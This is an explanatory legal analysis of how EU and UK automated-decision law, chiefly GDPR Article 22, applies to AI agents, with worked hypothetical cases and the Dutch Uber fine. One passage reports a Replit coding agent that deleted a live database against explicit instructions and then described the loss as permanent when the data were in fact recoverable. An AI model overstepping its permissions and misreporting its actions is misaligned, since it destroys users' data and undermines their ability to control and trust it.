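# Does automated-decision law built on after-the-fact review fit autonomous AI agents?

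## What do automated-decision laws require, and when do their duties apply?

Automated-decision laws govern decisions that organisations make about people by technical means, such as refusing a loan or rejecting a job applicant. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all have some version of these laws, and the best known is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They give the people concerned some mixture of rights to learn about the decision, get reasons, reach a human being and contest the outcome. Lawmakers seem mostly to have pictured one decision about one person, which a company could review if the person complained. That review may come too late when an AI agent can delete a file, pay a bill, suspend an account or publish a message within seconds of receiving a task.

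### Outputs, decisions and actions

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions through tools such as email, payments or databases, with little human approval of each step. EU law does not define the term, and the European Commission notes in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that people use it inconsistently. The Commission finds broad agreement, though, that an agent processes input from its environment and takes actions that may affect that environment. It adds that the AI Act, the EU's general statute on artificial intelligence, applies to agents anyway because they typically count as AI systems.

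In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, describes agents in which a language model breaks a goal into subtasks, calls on internal and external services to carry them out, and uses the results to decide the next step. In its example, an agent detects a business trip in an employee's calendar, contacts hotels, checks exchange rates, transport and weather, then buys the tickets and forwards the itinerary.

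In ordinary speech, people don't distinguish between the outputs, decisions and actions in an automated process. An output is whatever the system produces, such as a ranking of hotels or a credit score. The AI Act's definition of an AI system, reproduced in the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), lists "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" as outputs, so it treats a decision as one kind of output. Data protection lawyers use the word "decision" more narrowly. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000), a study of the rule that preceded Article 22 of the GDPR, describes a decision about a person as adopting a stance towards that person, such as granting or denying a request. The decision must also bind its maker to some degree, so that the maker is likely to act on it. An action is a step that changes something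 outside the system, such as sending a payment, deleting a record or delivering a message.

In a conventional credit check, the output, decision and action are easy to tell apart. A score of 480 is an output, the lender's rule against lending below 500 turns it into a decision, and sending the refusal is an action. An agent can combine these stages in one step. The AEPD describes an agent's calls to internet services as partial outputs that users may never notice, and a call that books a flight is also an action. Whether that call is a "decision" in the legal sense depends on the tests in Article 22.

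### Article 22 and where it came from

Article 22(1) of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22(2) makes three exceptions. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data), if EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

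Under Article 22(3), a controller that relies on a contract or on consent must provide its own safeguards. At a minimum, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If the controller relies on a legal authorisation, the safeguards come from the authorising law.

Article 22(3) sets no timetable for review. The right to contest a decision suggests review afterwards, since the decision must already exist, but nothing in Article 22(3) prevents a controller from hearing the person, or putting a human in charge, before the decision takes effect. Article 22(1) may also apply beforehand, depending on its interpretation. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, recounts that the Article 29 Working Party, the former joint body of EU data protection authorities, read it in 2017 as a prohibition, which binds the controller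 whether or not anyone complains. If it is only a right that individuals must invoke, the decisions can go ahead until somebody objects. Bygrave thought that national legislators could choose either form under the older EU rule.

Both the bar on certain automated decisions and the right to challenge automated results go back to France's *Act 78-17 of 6 January 1978*. The Act barred courts from basing any decision that involved an appraisal of human conduct on an automated profile of the person. It barred public and private bodies from basing such a decision solely on one. Rijo's short history mentions only the rule for courts, which makes the Act look narrower than it was. Section 3 gave people the right to know and dispute the data and logic behind automated results used against them.

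Very few countries had followed France in regulating automated decisions when the EU adopted its Data Protection Directive on 24 October 1995. Article 15 of the Directive spread the idea across the member states. Bygrave quotes the European Commission's two reasons for the rule. One was a fear that officials would defer to a computer's result because it looked objective. The other was people's interest in "participating in the making of decisions" that mattered to them, which, strictly speaking, happens before there is a decision to review.

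On Bygrave's reading, a person who successfully objected under the Directive could oblige the controller to review its criteria critically, but not to change them. In the text that Better Regulation reproduces, the contract exception in Article 15(2) applied if the organisation had granted the person's request or had suitable safeguards in place. Its only example of a safeguard was an arrangement for the person to put their point of view. The GDPR, which the EU adopted on 27 April 2016 and which has applied since 25 May 2018, added an exception for explicit consent and included human intervention and the right to contest the decision among the minimum safeguards.

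### A refused loan, day by day

These rights work most smoothly in consumer credit, where a new Consumer Credit Directive has spelled them out since 20 November 2026, the application date given by the European Commission. Countries have to put the Directive into effect through national law, and not all were ready. *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (Qué!, 2026) reported at the beginning of October that the Commission had given Spain two months to adapt its rules. The following case is invented and assumes a country that has put the Directive into effect. Article numbers refer to the final text from the Council of the EU.

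On Monday 23 November, a nurse applies on a lender's website for €6,000 to replace her car. The form tells her that the lender makes automated decisions and roughly how, because Article 13 of the GDPR requires controllers to provide this kind of information when they collect the data. A model scores her below the threshold, and the lender's software refuses the loan within minutes. The lender emails her the same day to say that it has refused the loan, that the assessment was automated, that she has a right to a human assessment, and how she can contest the result. Article 18(9) of the Consumer Credit Directive requires the lender to tell her all of this "without delay".

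On Tuesday she asks for an explanation under Article 18(8). The lender replies on Friday that the model treated three months of low income in the spring as job loss. On Monday 30 November she answers that she was on parental leave, attaches a letter from her employer and asks for a review. A loan officer with the authority to overrule the score reads the file on Thursday 3 December, corrects the income figure and approves the loan.

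That took ten days, but Article 18(8) sets no deadline for the explanation or the review, so a slower lender could have taken much longer. The process still corrected the mistake, for three fairly clear reasons. One company was responsible for a single, dated refusal. The loan officer had records to review, because Article 18(4) requires creditors to document their assessment procedures and keep the information they used. And the refusal had changed little. The nurse may have paid for a rental car or missed the car she wanted, but approval in December left her close to where approval in November would have.

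The Directive treats the opposite mistake, lending after a faulty assessment, differently. Once the lender has concluded an agreement, Article 18(7) bars it from cancelling the loan or worsening its terms because it carried out the assessment incorrectly, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information. Since the lender generally cannot undo the loan for its own error, Article 18(1) requires a thorough assessment before the agreement.

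### An account closed within a minute

Now suppose a bank gives an agent access to its account database, payment system and email, and instructs it to contain suspected fraud. At 14:02 on the same Monday, the agent flags an incoming transfer of €3,100 to a customer who has just sold his motorcycle. It closes his account 15 seconds later and returns the money to the buyer 15 seconds after that. Before the minute is over, it also reports him to a fraud register that other lenders consult. The customer finds out at 14:40, when a shop declines his card.

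Suppose he has every right that the nurse had. Bank staff can reopen the account the same afternoon. Recovering the money is harder, because the buyer may now have both the motorcycle and the money paid for it, and may be unreachable. The bank can compensate the customer from its own funds, but that makes up for the loss without undoing it. The register can delete the entry, but a lender that consulted it in the meantime may already have turned him down. Data protection law has long dealt with this last problem. Section 38 of the French Act of 1978 generally required an organisation that had passed on data to notify the recipient of any correction. Such a notice corrects the recipient's records but does not reverse anything the recipient did before it arrived.

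The episode is also harder to explain. It is unclear whether the explanation should cover the initial flag, the closure, the repayment or the report, and whether the bank made one decision or four. A log of the agent's tool calls would show what happened and when, but not necessarily why the agent closed the account when it could have placed a temporary hold on the transfer. The AEPD advises organisations to record the inputs, intermediate data and configuration behind a decision so that they can repeat it, which suggests that agents do not leave an adequate record by default.

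In the same guidance, the AEPD lists permanent deletion of data, sending communications and making payments as examples of irreversible actions, and recommends that designers require human approval before an agent takes them. Two of the agent's three steps against the customer are on that list. The AEPD also warns that some automated actions may harm people without falling under Article 22, such as an email that compromises confidential data, and leaves these to the controller's risk management. The customer may therefore have fewer rights than the nurse.

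The agent's speed matters because it removes the time in which somebody might have stepped in, so any mistake has to be caught in later review. The AEPD suggests that an organisation start its analysis by imagining an office assistant or an outside agency carrying out the same operations. A human fraud officer might have done the same things, and the payment and the report would have been just as hard to retract, but the officer would probably have needed an afternoon. In that time the customer could have rung the bank, or a colleague could have asked about the motorcycle.

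The contrast between the two cases suggests three conditions for later review, that is, for explanation, human reconsideration or challenge after a decision has taken effect:

1. There is an identifiable decision.
2. There is a record from which someone can give reasons.
3. The effect is one that someone can still undo.

This test comes from this reference, not from Article 22 or the Consumer Credit Directive, and a decision that fails it may still be lawful. The conditions are matters of degree, and a decision can meet one without meeting the others. A payment may be well logged but impossible to recover, while a bank can reopen an account even if nobody understands why the agent closed it. Better engineering can probably help most with the first two conditions. It is difficult to see what would satisfy the third for a message that someone has already read and acted on.

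### When the duties apply

Sorting the main duties in these laws by time shows that only some apply after the event, so the usual description of them as after-the-fact law is only partly right. If all the duties came after the event, failing the test would leave a person with very little.

| When | Duty | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Inform people about automated decisions when collecting their data | GDPR, Article 13 |
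| Before | Have a contractual need, a legal authorisation or explicit consent for a solely automated decision with significant effects | GDPR, Article 22(1) and (2) |
| Before | Assess creditworthiness before concluding a loan | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(1) |
| Before | Give at least two months' notice of the standard termination of an open-end credit agreement | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 28(1) |
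| During | Keep a high-risk AI system under human oversight while it is in use | AI Act, Article 14, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Before if possible, otherwise immediately after | Give reasons for ending a consumer's right to draw on a credit line | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 28(2) |
| After | Inform the applicant of a refusal and of the right to human assessment | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(9) |
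| Mostly after | Provide human intervention, hear the person and allow a challenge | GDPR, Article 22(3); Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |

American adverse-action notices tell people that a lender, insurer or employer has turned them down or worsened their terms. Most of these notices would go near the bottom of the table, except in hiring.

A controller that ignores the duties in the upper rows breaks the law before any agent has acted. But of the duties in the table that come before the action, only the two months' notice reliably delays a particular action long enough for the person to do something about it. A lender can meet the information duty, and settle which exception it relies on, when it designs its application form, and neither step then delays individual refusals. The creditworthiness assessment must come before each loan, but software may carry it out.

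Even that protection has a gap when an agent makes the decision. Under Article 28(2), a creditor may end a consumer's right to draw on a credit line without the two months' notice if the agreement allows it and there are objectively justified reasons. The creditor must give its reasons beforehand where possible, and immediately afterwards at the latest. If advance notice is not possible, an agent can meet that deadline by cutting off the credit and emailing the reasons in the same second, which gives the consumer no chance to reply first.

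## Is an agent's action a "decision" under GDPR Article 22?

Article 22 covers an agent's action if the action amounts to a decision about a person, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on that person. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA, that all three conditions must hold. Closing someone's bank account will usually meet them, but wiping a database of customer records usually won't, even if the customers suffer more from it.

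### What counts as a decision

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the SCHUFA case shows how broadly the word can be read. SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness for lenders. A lender turned down a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to intervene. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could already be an automated decision.

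The Court held that a score is a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making, performing or ending a contract with the person scored. Under recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, a decision "may include a measure", and the Court read "decision" as broad enough to cover the result of a calculation. It also relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that this finding is what makes the score a decision. The same score might be mere information to a bank that weighed it against other evidence.

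An agent produces many intermediate outputs of this kind, such as a label on an email or a ranking of suspects. Under the SCHUFA test, whether such an output is a decision depends on how often it settles the outcome, which a company could check in its own records. If a company closes 97 of every 100 accounts that its agent labels "likely fraud", the label is probably a decision, even if the company calls it something else.

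The Court's other main argument was that a narrower reading of "decision" would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision and the score was merely a "preparatory act", SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it had not made a decision, and the bank could not explain it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The ruling closes the gap by placing the duties of Article 22 on the credit agency "rather than just on the lender", as the lawyer Ruth Boardman writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*.

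That argument applies almost directly to an agent that calls an outside company's scoring service and nearly always follows the score. It applies less well to an agent that does everything inside one company, because the company that closes the account also holds the intermediate outputs. There it seems simpler to treat the closure as the decision and the earlier steps as the automated processing behind it. SCHUFA does not settle the point, and De Cooman lists the meaning of "decision" in multi-stage profiling as one of four disputes among Article 22 scholars. If a company may split an agent's run into small steps and assess each one separately, every step may look too minor for Article 22, even though together they lead to the closure of someone's account. The Court's concern about circumvention suggests that it would resist this.

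The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has also tried to set a lower limit on what counts as a decision. Its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), describes a decision as a conclusion that someone or something reaches "after consideration or analysis" and that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. On the ICO's view, a system that merely applies a human's rule, such as a shop terminal that rejects a type of card the shop does not accept, is not making a decision of its own. But a lettings platform does make one if it analyses someone's rental history, payments and behaviour to judge whether they may rent an expensive property. The ICO's consultation (2026) on the draft closed on 29 May.

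Agents will often fall on the same side of this line as the lettings platform. A script that closes accounts after two years without a login applies a rule, but an agent told to "deal with problem customers" has to work out who they are. The vaguer the instruction, the more of the decision is left to the software. But an EU company would be unwise to rely heavily on the ICO's distinction. The Court of Justice did not make that distinction in SCHUFA, and a human rule such as "close every account that scores above 80" still depends on an automated score.

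### When a human takes the decision out of Article 22

SCHUFA does little to clarify "based solely on automated processing", because the Wiesbaden court's question already assumed an automated score. UK law now defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. In its draft, the ICO expects the human to understand the system, consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the result. This involvement is required for every decision about a person, so neither spot checks nor having designed the system is enough. An HR manager who reviews clocking-in data before deciding to warn an employee about lateness meets the standard.

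The ICO also says the human involvement has to come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while the human can still change it. A decision that a human reconsiders only on request, however carefully, is therefore still automated and subject to the rules, with the reconsideration serving as a safeguard.

The AEPD describes four ways of dividing work between agent and human: the agent proposes and the human operates, the two collaborate, the agent operates with human consultation or approval, or the agent operates while the human observes. Under the ICO's test, a decision would normally still be solely automated if the human only observes. For example, an employee who watches an agent work in a browser has not reviewed a refund refusal that takes effect as soon as it appears on the screen.

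Actions that need human approval are harder to classify. If staff almost always accept the agent's recommendation, the SCHUFA reasoning suggests that the recommendation may itself be an automated decision, just as the score was a decision even though the bank made the final choice. Requiring approval therefore doesn't reliably take an agent's action outside Article 22, because the classification depends on what the approvers do in practice.

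### Which effects are serious enough

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's legal status or rights, for instance by refusing a benefit or imposing a fine. "Similarly significant" effects are less clearly defined. The AEPD asks whether the decision could significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. The ICO's draft lists areas of life to consider, including money, work, health, housing and reputation. A streaming service's film recommendations are normally not significant enough.

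The ICO's draft includes an example close to what agents do. It says an automated freeze on a bank account for suspected fraud can be significant because it affects the person's finances and "may have knock-on effects elsewhere". SCHUFA also rests on an indirect effect, since the score harmed OQ only through what a lender did with it. Harm caused by another organisation's response can therefore count, at least if that response is almost automatic. An agent's report to a fraud register might qualify if lenders nearly always turn away the people on it, but the case is much weaker if lenders only make further enquiries.

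The same decision can also be trivial for one person and serious for another. The ICO says an organisation that cannot confidently tell these people apart should apply the safeguards to everyone. That may be the only workable approach for a company whose agent handles thousands of varied requests.

### How the Spanish and British authorities classify agent actions

Neither authority has created a separate category for agents. The AEPD says that using an agent involves automation but not always an automated decision. In its example, an agent that finds events online, summarises them and sends them to employees according to their declared interests does not engage Article 22. If an agent's decisions do meet the tests, the usual exceptions, safeguards and information duties apply.

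The AEPD also treats an action's seriousness and reversibility as separate from whether the action is an automated decision, so a serious, irreversible action can still fall outside Article 22.

The ICO published a report on agents in January 2026. Its chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* says that decisions by agents with legal or significant effects "may be considered" automated decisions, in which case organisations must inform people and let them contest the outcome. *UK Regulator to Agentic AI Developers and Deployers* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, puts this more firmly, saying that the rules apply whenever an agent's actions significantly affect individuals. That goes too far, because it ignores whether the action is a decision and whether a human took part. The ICO's report is also only early thinking, and Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*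 notes that the ICO explicitly says it is not guidance.

Both authorities pay more attention to how errors spread than to any single action. In the AEPD's example, an agent sends a badly written query to a database, gets incomplete data about a person, treats the data as complete, draws wrong inferences and carries out the wrong tasks. The ICO describes "cascading hallucinations", in which plausible but false information passes between agents or through the stages of a decision. False information that stays in an agent's memory can affect many later decisions. The original mistake may thus occur in a step that nobody would call a decision. Article 22 deals with the outcome, while the mistake comes under the GDPR's general duty to keep personal data accurate, which applies at every step.

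### A prohibition or a right to object?

Some disputed the EU authorities' reading of Article 22(1) as a prohibition. Its wording, a "right not to be subject" to such decisions, fits fairly well with a right that people must invoke. The International Association of Privacy Professionals' *Did the WP29 misinterpret the GDPR on automated decision-making?* reported the disagreement while the authorities' guidelines were still in draft. Elle Todd, a lawyer at CMS London, observed that the ICO then described it as a right that a person may exercise.

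The Court of Justice agreed with the authorities in SCHUFA, describing Article 22(1) as "a prohibition in principle", which a controller can infringe even if the person concerned never invokes it. The Court inferred this from Article 22(2) and recital 71, which allow decisions covered by Article 22(1) only in the listed cases. The exception for explicit consent supports that inference. If people merely had a right to object, a controller could automate decisions about everyone who did not object, and would have little reason to ask anyone for consent.

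Scholars had reached the same view, including in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025). The paper notes that some call Article 22 the "Kafka provision" and that the equivalent rule before the GDPR was little used. Even a prohibition that applies without a complaint needs a regulator or court to enforce it.

For agents, it matters a great deal whether Article 22 is read as a right to object or as a prohibition. A right to object does little for somebody who learns of the decision when their card stops working. A prohibition requires the controller to identify an exception before the agent acts, which is difficult if the agent chooses its own steps. The law firm Bristows makes the general point that data protection law expects organisations to think about their processing in advance, which they cannot fully do once they have delegated the details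 to an agent. An agent with broad permissions may take a significant decision that its controller never planned for. Under a prohibition, that decision is unlawful from the moment it takes effect unless an exception happens to cover it. The safest response is probably to withhold the tools that make such decisions possible.

The right-based reading lost in the EU but has largely become law in the UK. New Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 there on 5 February 2026, as Emma Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The ICO describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*). The main surviving prohibition covers decisions based on special category data, such as information about health, ethnicity or political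 opinions. Bristows thinks it will still apply widely because customers and job applicants volunteer so much of this information.

### What the exceptions require of an agent

In the EU, a controller whose agent takes decisions covered by Article 22 must rely on a contract, a law or explicit consent. The contract exception requires the decision to be necessary, which EU regulators have interpreted to mean that no less intrusive method would work. Speed and low cost, the usual reasons for using an agent, don't by themselves meet this test, which the Commission proposed to relax in November 2025.

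The exception for decisions authorised by law is more promising for agents that look for fraud, because recital 71 names fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as something a law may authorise. But the Court held in SCHUFA that such a law must respect the GDPR's general principles and its rules on lawful processing, so a member state cannot make a practice legal just by authorising it. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about Germany's statute, which regulated the use of credit scores but not their creation.

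Explicit consent must come from the person the decision affects. A company can ask its customers for consent, but it will rarely have consent from other people its agent deals with, such as the recipient of a payment.

Where a law authorises the decision, the Court required the same minimum safeguards that Article 22(3) prescribes for contracts and consent. It also required earlier steps to use appropriate statistical methods, minimise errors, correct inaccurate data, keep data secure and protect against discrimination. Article 22(4) prohibits basing decisions under any of the exceptions on special category data unless the person has explicitly consented to its use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both cases also require suitable safeguards.

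### From a complaint to a closed account in six steps

In a hypothetical case, a mobile phone operator in the EU gives an AI customer-service agent access to its billing system, its email and an outside fraud-scoring service. A customer writes to dispute €140 of roaming charges on her bill, saying she was in hospital at the time of the calls. The agent then takes six steps, and no employee looks at the case.

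| Step | Under Article 22? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the email and labels it a billing dispute | Probably not | The label only determines which procedure comes next |
| 2. Retrieves her call records and payment history | No | Looking up data does not settle anything about her |
| 3. Sends her details to a scoring company, which returns a fraud risk of 91 out of 100 | Yes, if the operator nearly always acts on high scores | SCHUFA |
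| 4. Refuses the refund | Possibly | It is an automated decision, but the effect may be too small |
| 5. Emails her the refusal with her call records, and copies in an old address that her former husband still reads | No | The disclosure is a security failure and not a decision about her |
| 6. Closes her account and disconnects her number | Yes | It ends her contract and cuts off her phone |

The operator is the controller for every step except the scoring. It chose to use an agent for customer service, and it remains responsible even though no employee took part. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, the AEPD's approach is that an agent may carry out tasks, but the organisation that deploys it stays responsible. The agent cannot be a controller, and the ICO likewise rejects treating agents as legal entities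 that organisations could blame for errors. The scoring company is a separate controller for its score, as SCHUFA was. The firm that supplies the agent would normally be a processor, handling the data on the operator's behalf, unless it also uses the data for its own purposes, such as training its models.

Not every lawyer finds it this easy to identify the controller. Bristows asks whether it might instead be the developer, who designed the agent's functions and safeguards, and expects that courts and regulators may settle on joint control by developers and deployers. That could give the customer more companies to hold responsible but make it less clear whom to write to. CIANum, the French government's advisory council on AI, also warns in *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026) that when data move between several agents and outside services, people may struggle to find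 out which controller should answer their request.

Steps 4 and 6 show how much the application of Article 22 depends on an action's effect. The refusal costs the customer €140, which some people would hardly notice and others would need for food, and she keeps her legal claim to the money. The operator cannot tell which customers the loss would seriously affect, so under the ICO's advice it should give the safeguards to everyone whose refund it refuses. The closure is a clearer case because it ends a contract, and somebody without a working phone number may be unable to log in to her bank or hear from the hospital.

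The operator therefore needs an exception for step 6. The argument that the closure was necessary for the contract looks weak, because the operator could have blocked roaming overnight and had an employee read the email in the morning. A clause deep in the terms and conditions would not be explicit consent. A national law on telecoms fraud might authorise the closure, if such a law exists and contains safeguards. If no exception applies, the closure is unlawful, whether or not the customer complains. Even if one does apply, Article 22(4) restricts decisions "based on" health data, which includes the customer's hospital stay. If a language model received the whole email as input, it is hard to establish whether the stay influenced the result.

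If an employee with real authority had examined the file before step 6, the operator's closure would probably have fallen outside Article 22. The scoring company might still have been covered, because its score would be an automated decision if the operator's staff hardly ever departed from a high score, even with an employee reviewing the file.

### Harm without a decision about the person

In step 5, the agent sent the email to the wrong address, which may harm the customer more than the refusal. She cannot use Article 22 against this error, because the agent did not judge her or grant or deny her anything when it made it. Much of what can go wrong with agents likewise involves no decision about the person harmed.

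In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database although he had told it to make no changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent's messages described the loss as permanent, but Lemkin then restored the data. Replit's chief executive acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable.

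If the GDPR had applied, those executives would have been data subjects and Lemkin's company most likely the controller, with Replit as its processor. But the deletion was not a decision about any of them, because it did not depend on who they were. The agent could have deleted a table of spare parts in the same way. The GDPR's security rules cover such an event. They require protection against accidental loss, the ability to restore data and, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, a report to the regulator within 72 hours where feasible. People can also claim compensation for damage caused by an infringement. Article 22 gives them no right to have a human reconsider the deletion, and reconsidering it would be of little use without a backup.

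*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the data protection analysis of systems that act "the simplest and the least adequate". The analysis is simple because the controller that deployed the agent is responsible. The work leaves open whether the agent had authority to act and whether anyone can reverse the action, the questions that mattered most to Lemkin.

If a company's agent posts an article that falsely accuses a named plumber of fraud, the company is the controller and the plumber can demand correction or erasure, but it is doubtful whether the post is also a decision about him. Publishing a statement about someone is not obviously the same as deciding how to treat him, and SCHUFA concerned a score that led almost directly to refusals. One could still argue that the agent made a decision, because it evaluated his conduct and reached a conclusion that damaged his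 reputation, which is among the effects on the ICO's list. A blacklist that customers routinely relied on would more likely count as a decision than an article would.

### Agents that act for their own user

Article 22 fits least well when a private person uses an agent. CIANum warns that such an agent may make decisions or perform acts that have legal effects for its user. Suppose a man asks an assistant to cut his household bills, and it replaces his home insurance with a cheaper policy that excludes floods. The effect on him is legal and may be severe, but because he set the task, it is hard to say that another party has subjected him to a decision.

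Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on the role of the company that supplies the assistant. If the company only carries out his instructions, he determines the purpose of the processing, and the GDPR exempts individuals who process data for purely personal or household activities. If the company builds a profile of him and uses it to steer him towards insurers that pay it commission, the company looks like a controller, and Article 22 may apply to its choices. He could then ask for a human at the company to intervene, but that person could not restore the old policy, because it was a contract with an insurer that had accepted a cancellation that looked valid.

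The household exemption also affects people other than the agent's user. If the man's agent screens babysitters' applications and rejects one, the rejected babysitter may have no claim against him under Article 22, whereas a childcare agency using the same software would be a controller with full duties. The exemption does not by itself protect the company that supplies the software, but the extent of that company's responsibility for each user's choices is unsettled. The AEPD's guidance does not cover domestic use.

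Private agents can also make it unclear whether a business can rely on one of the exceptions. The AEPD points out that an agent might give consent or enter into a contract on its user's behalf by mistake or because of an attack, and it wants some control over agents before they give consent automatically. Suppose the new insurer's website asks customers to consent to automated decisions on their claims, and the man's assistant ticks the box. The insurer may be unable to tell whether he or his software ticked it, and if the assistant's tick does not count as his explicit consent, the insurer needs another exception.

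## What happened when Uber's software suspended drivers without human review?

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber, the largest yet for breaking Article 22. Uber's software suspended drivers from the app by itself, which immediately stopped their income from Uber, whereas in SCHUFA a lender received the score and then refused the loan. The Uber case is therefore probably the closest precedent so far for an agent that can act on people's accounts.

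### From a French complaint to a Dutch fine

In 2020, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained about Uber to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, on behalf of a group of drivers. The complaint covered automated deactivations, the information Uber gave drivers and its transfers of their data outside the EU, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the Dutch data protection authority (AP) led the investigation and the CNIL cooperated.

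The group consisted of 171 drivers, and the events took place between 2018 and 2022, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026), a summary from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated a driver's account on suspicion of fraud or if customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Suspected fraud included taking unnecessary detours to inflate the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them, according to Sterling's Reuters article *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026).

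The AP found that Uber had infringed two articles of the GDPR. Uber had broken Article 22's prohibition because the decisions involved a "complete absence of human intervention", as the CNIL puts it, and because a driver with a blocked account cannot earn money through the app. It had also broken Article 13 by telling drivers too little about the automated decisions. Neither the French nor the European summary explains why Uber could not rely on an exception, such as contractual necessity.

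Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being", in a statement quoted by the trade publication PPC Land. On her view, a good appeals process would not have been enough, because a person needed to check the decisions before they took effect. The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive requires this kind of check for platform workers.

The AP set the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover of about €44.5 billion. PPC Land calculates that the fine was 1.85% of turnover, a little under half of the 4% maximum. The same French complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for the data transfers.

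Uber has appealed the new fine, and there was no final judgment when the EDPB published its summary on 8 October 2026. The amount may well change. By May 2026, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled by courts or was still being contested by companies, according to an analysis cited by PPC Land.

### What Uber disputes

Uber told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review. It also denied ever automating a permanent deactivation. The AP's findings and Uber's replies only partly concern the same events.

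| Trigger and effect | The AP's finding | Uber's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud, temporary deactivation | Fully automated | Usually brief |
| Suspected fraud, permanent deactivation | Not among the announced findings | People reviewed each case |
| Low ratings, temporary deactivation | Fully automated | Only a general reference to human review and appeals |
| Persistently low ratings, permanent deactivation | Fully automated | It never automated permanent deactivations |

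The last row contains the main factual dispute, and The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (2026) predicts that the appeal will depend on it. Uber's denial seems to conflict with its statement, reported in Gore-Langton's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026), that it "no longer" deactivated accounts permanently through automated systems alone. That suggests it once did. However, the article paraphrases Uber here, so "no longer" may be the newspaper's wording.

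Uber's reply does not really contradict the AP on temporary suspensions, because a suspension can be both brief and fully automated. Brevity matters mainly to whether a suspension affected the driver significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. Uber might have a good argument about a ten-minute suspension on a quiet morning, but "usually brief" is hard to assess without figures on how long the suspensions lasted.

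Uber also says that its current policies include human review and let drivers dispute a suspension. In a statement to the Associated Press, quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber said the Dutch regulator had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". The regulator agrees that the violations have stopped. But Uber's current safeguards are weak evidence of what a driver could do in 2019. Even with a working appeals process, the original decisions would have been just as automated.

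Uber bases its claim that the case affected few drivers on its statement, reported by Sterling, that low customer ratings led to the deactivation of 126 drivers in Europe in 2021. Divided among 126 people, the fine would come to about €6.5 million each, which helps explain why Uber calls it disproportionate. But the count of 126 covers only one year of the period and excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud. The AP has not published a total, and one can't be inferred from the number of complainants, 171, because their complaint also dealt with other matters and came only from France.

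### The earlier cases in Amsterdam

The AP's announced findings do not include permanent deactivation for fraud. Four drivers had already sued Uber in Amsterdam after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour and that its risk team made the decision. Two employees had to agree before the company deactivated anyone, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first judgment.

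The Amsterdam District Court accepted this account in March 2021, mostly for a procedural reason. Dutch civil courts treat a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it, and the drivers had not contested Uber's description of the risk team. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains this reasoning and treats the case as clear-cut, since "a whole team took the decisions".

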